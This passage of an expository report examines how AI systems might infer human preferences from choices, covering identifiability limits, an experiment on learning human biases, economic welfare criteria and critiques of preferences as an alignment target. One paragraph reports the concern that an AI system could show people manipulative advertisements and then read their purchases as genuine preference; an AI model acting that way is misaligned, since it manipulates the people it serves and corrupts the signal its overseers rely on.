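Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about one another's motives. They couldn't do so from behaviour alone, so they must share assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make, perhaps because everyone uses similar mental processes to judge themselves and others. An AI system could adopt the same assumptions. It would then reject the reversed model of the woman, in which she hates money and keeps taking it by mistake, because hardly anyone would believe it.

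But the designer would have to assume that people are right when they agree, and they agree least in the difficult cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Nearly everyone would accept that a man who trips didn't want to fall, but people might disagree about whether a woman who gives away half her money is generous or is giving in to pressure.

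Another approach is to learn how a person errs in tasks where her goal is already known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using 12 kinds of simulated people who moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind planned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second version, without known rewards, started from the assumption that people plan perfectly and adjusted it to fit their behaviour.

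The table shows the share of the maximum reward a system earned by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over all 12 kinds of people. The last column shows how often the system predicted the perfect planner's actions on new grids.

| Model of the person | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes logit errors | 79.7% | 59.8% |
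| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns both, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version with no starting assumption predicted best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It scored the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the rewards had little to do with what anyone wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that, without an assumption about the planner, a model can fit the choices well and still infer the wrong reward.

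Shah and colleagues are cautious about the two successful versions because the network planned poorly. When they replaced it with an exact planning model, the reward earned for a perfect planner rose from about 87% to 98%. They conclude that the network's poor planning loses much more reward than learning people's biases gains. But that depends on the person, since the exact model earned less than 9% for two of the six kinds of people who made random errors, and averaged only 71.9% over all 12 kinds.

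Learning from known goals also assumes that people plan the same way across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption, and it requires someone to know the goal in the training tasks. For the woman in the laboratory, an analyst could use choices such as (10, 2) against (8, 2) and assume that she wants the extra $2. That would determine the sign of λ, but her mistakes about money may not resemble her mistakes about generosity.

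If the system knows a person's bias, the bias can even be useful. *Human irrationality* describes a case where a rational person would avoid a hole wherever the larger reward was, so the system learns nothing about her preferences from her route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the system can tell what she wants.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more general assumption, that people's errors come from making sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A system that assumes this can give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. The assumption excludes the reversed woman only because it includes the claim that she uses her effort to get what she wants. Limits on effort alone don't exclude her, because finding the worst option under −U takes exactly as much work as finding the best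 one under U.

The remaining option is to use data other than choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. She decides to call. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the winning pair. These opposite rewards lead to the same call through different calculations in her head. An observer who could inspect those calculations could tell which she wanted, provided he knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

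Some extra data are less informative. Response times can't separate the woman from her reversed counterpart, because the drift-diffusion model multiplies the utility difference by d, and changing both signs again leaves the predictions the same. Asking her would help only if the observer assumes she knows what she wants and is trying to say so.

### Predicting choices and judging them

Suppose an analyst has settled the sign of λ and found that γ = 0.25 predicts the woman's choices better than any rival. Even then, x + 0.25y may not describe what is good for her or what she would endorse on reflection. She might wish she were more generous, or she might need the money for rent and regret every dollar she gave away. Her choices in the experiment could be the same either way.

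Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "preferences". Welfare preferences concern only a person's own wellbeing, all-things-considered preferences include her moral views, and elicited preferences are whatever a particular method of asking brings out. An experiment on giving measures elicited preferences. The estimated γ may be part of the woman's all-things-considered preferences, or it may partly reflect what she thought the experimenter expected.

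Economists face this problem whenever they judge a policy by what people choose. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that requires no theory of what people really want. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. An analyst can discard choices in which she clearly misunderstood the options. But the criterion often gives no answer. If a woman refuses to make a sale when the option is called "X" but accepts when it is called "sell", neither selling nor refusing counts as better for her. Random errors make this worse, because someone who follows the logit rule will eventually choose every option.

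Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2007 that economists can identify some mistakes by making modest assumptions about preferences. For example, a gambler might pay extra to bet on tails after three heads in a row because she misjudges the odds, or because she values money more when the coin lands on tails. The first explanation is far more plausible, but concluding that her belief is mistaken requires assuming that she values money equally either way.

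Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that much of this work assumes that people who make mistakes still have consistent, rational preferences underneath. If someone takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, there may be no fact about which she prefers. This objection seems right for some choices, and a utility function with an error rule hides the problem because it always assigns her a preference, even if she has none.

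Deciding which part of a model represents a mistake is also a judgement. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a walker heading to a café gives in to temptation and stops at a donut shop. Their model treats the café as what she prefers and the pull of the donuts as a bias. The model would make the same predictions if the donuts were relabelled as what she really wants and her plan to reach the café as the mistake. Most people would probably say she really prefers the café, but they would be relying on a view about which of her wishes deserves more respect.

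### The case against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences except in narrow tasks. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences may wrongly predict what people would prefer in new situations. A record of the woman giving $8 to a stranger doesn't show whether she acted from sympathy, fairness or a wish to look good, and each motive would lead to different choices in other situations.

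They also doubt that people can always rank their options. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. An extra $100 for moving should lead her to move if she is indifferent, but it may not if she finds the two lives incomparable. A logit model can't represent this difference and would account for her lack of response with a low λ.

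Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they love the products. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* argues more generally that knowing a system satisfies people's expressed preferences isn't enough to tell whether it respects those people or shapes what they want.

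Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that each system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot developers already do something like this. A labeller who decides which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful is judging them by a standard, and may not want either reply herself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* repeats this interpretation. *Position (2026)*, which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, likewise rejects training on a single target that averages away disagreement.

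Their proposal allows reward learning where people are willing to trade their values against one another, as shoppers do when they weigh price against quality in groceries. The laboratory choices in this report are of that kind, so the critique applies less to measuring γ than to using it elsewhere.

### How defenders answer

Defenders of preference-based AI usually mean something broader by "preferences". *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* summarises Stuart Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are. *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* explains that these preferences already include long-term wishes, such as not becoming enfeebled by dependence on machines. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answers the objection that people's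 values are too diverse by saying that nobody he knows in the field plans to give machines a single universal set of values.

The broader definition addresses much of the critique, since it can include fairness, promises and how a person wants her own preferences to develop. It also makes preferences harder to infer. People choose between groceries, routes and divisions of $12, but rarely between whole futures, so a system would have to extrapolate much further from the choices it observes.

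Uncertainty is a useful safeguard because it gives a machine a reason to ask before acting, but the machine still needs assumptions. If it gave equal probability to U and −U, their average would be zero for every option, and it would have no reason to prefer one over another. Asking the woman wouldn't help if its model also allowed for the possibility that she reliably gives the opposite of the answer she means.

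Replacing preferences with standards doesn't avoid this problem either. Labellers who judge whether a reply is harmful also make mistakes and have biases. A developer who fits a logit model to their judgements still has to assume that labellers asked for the less harmful reply are trying to pick it.
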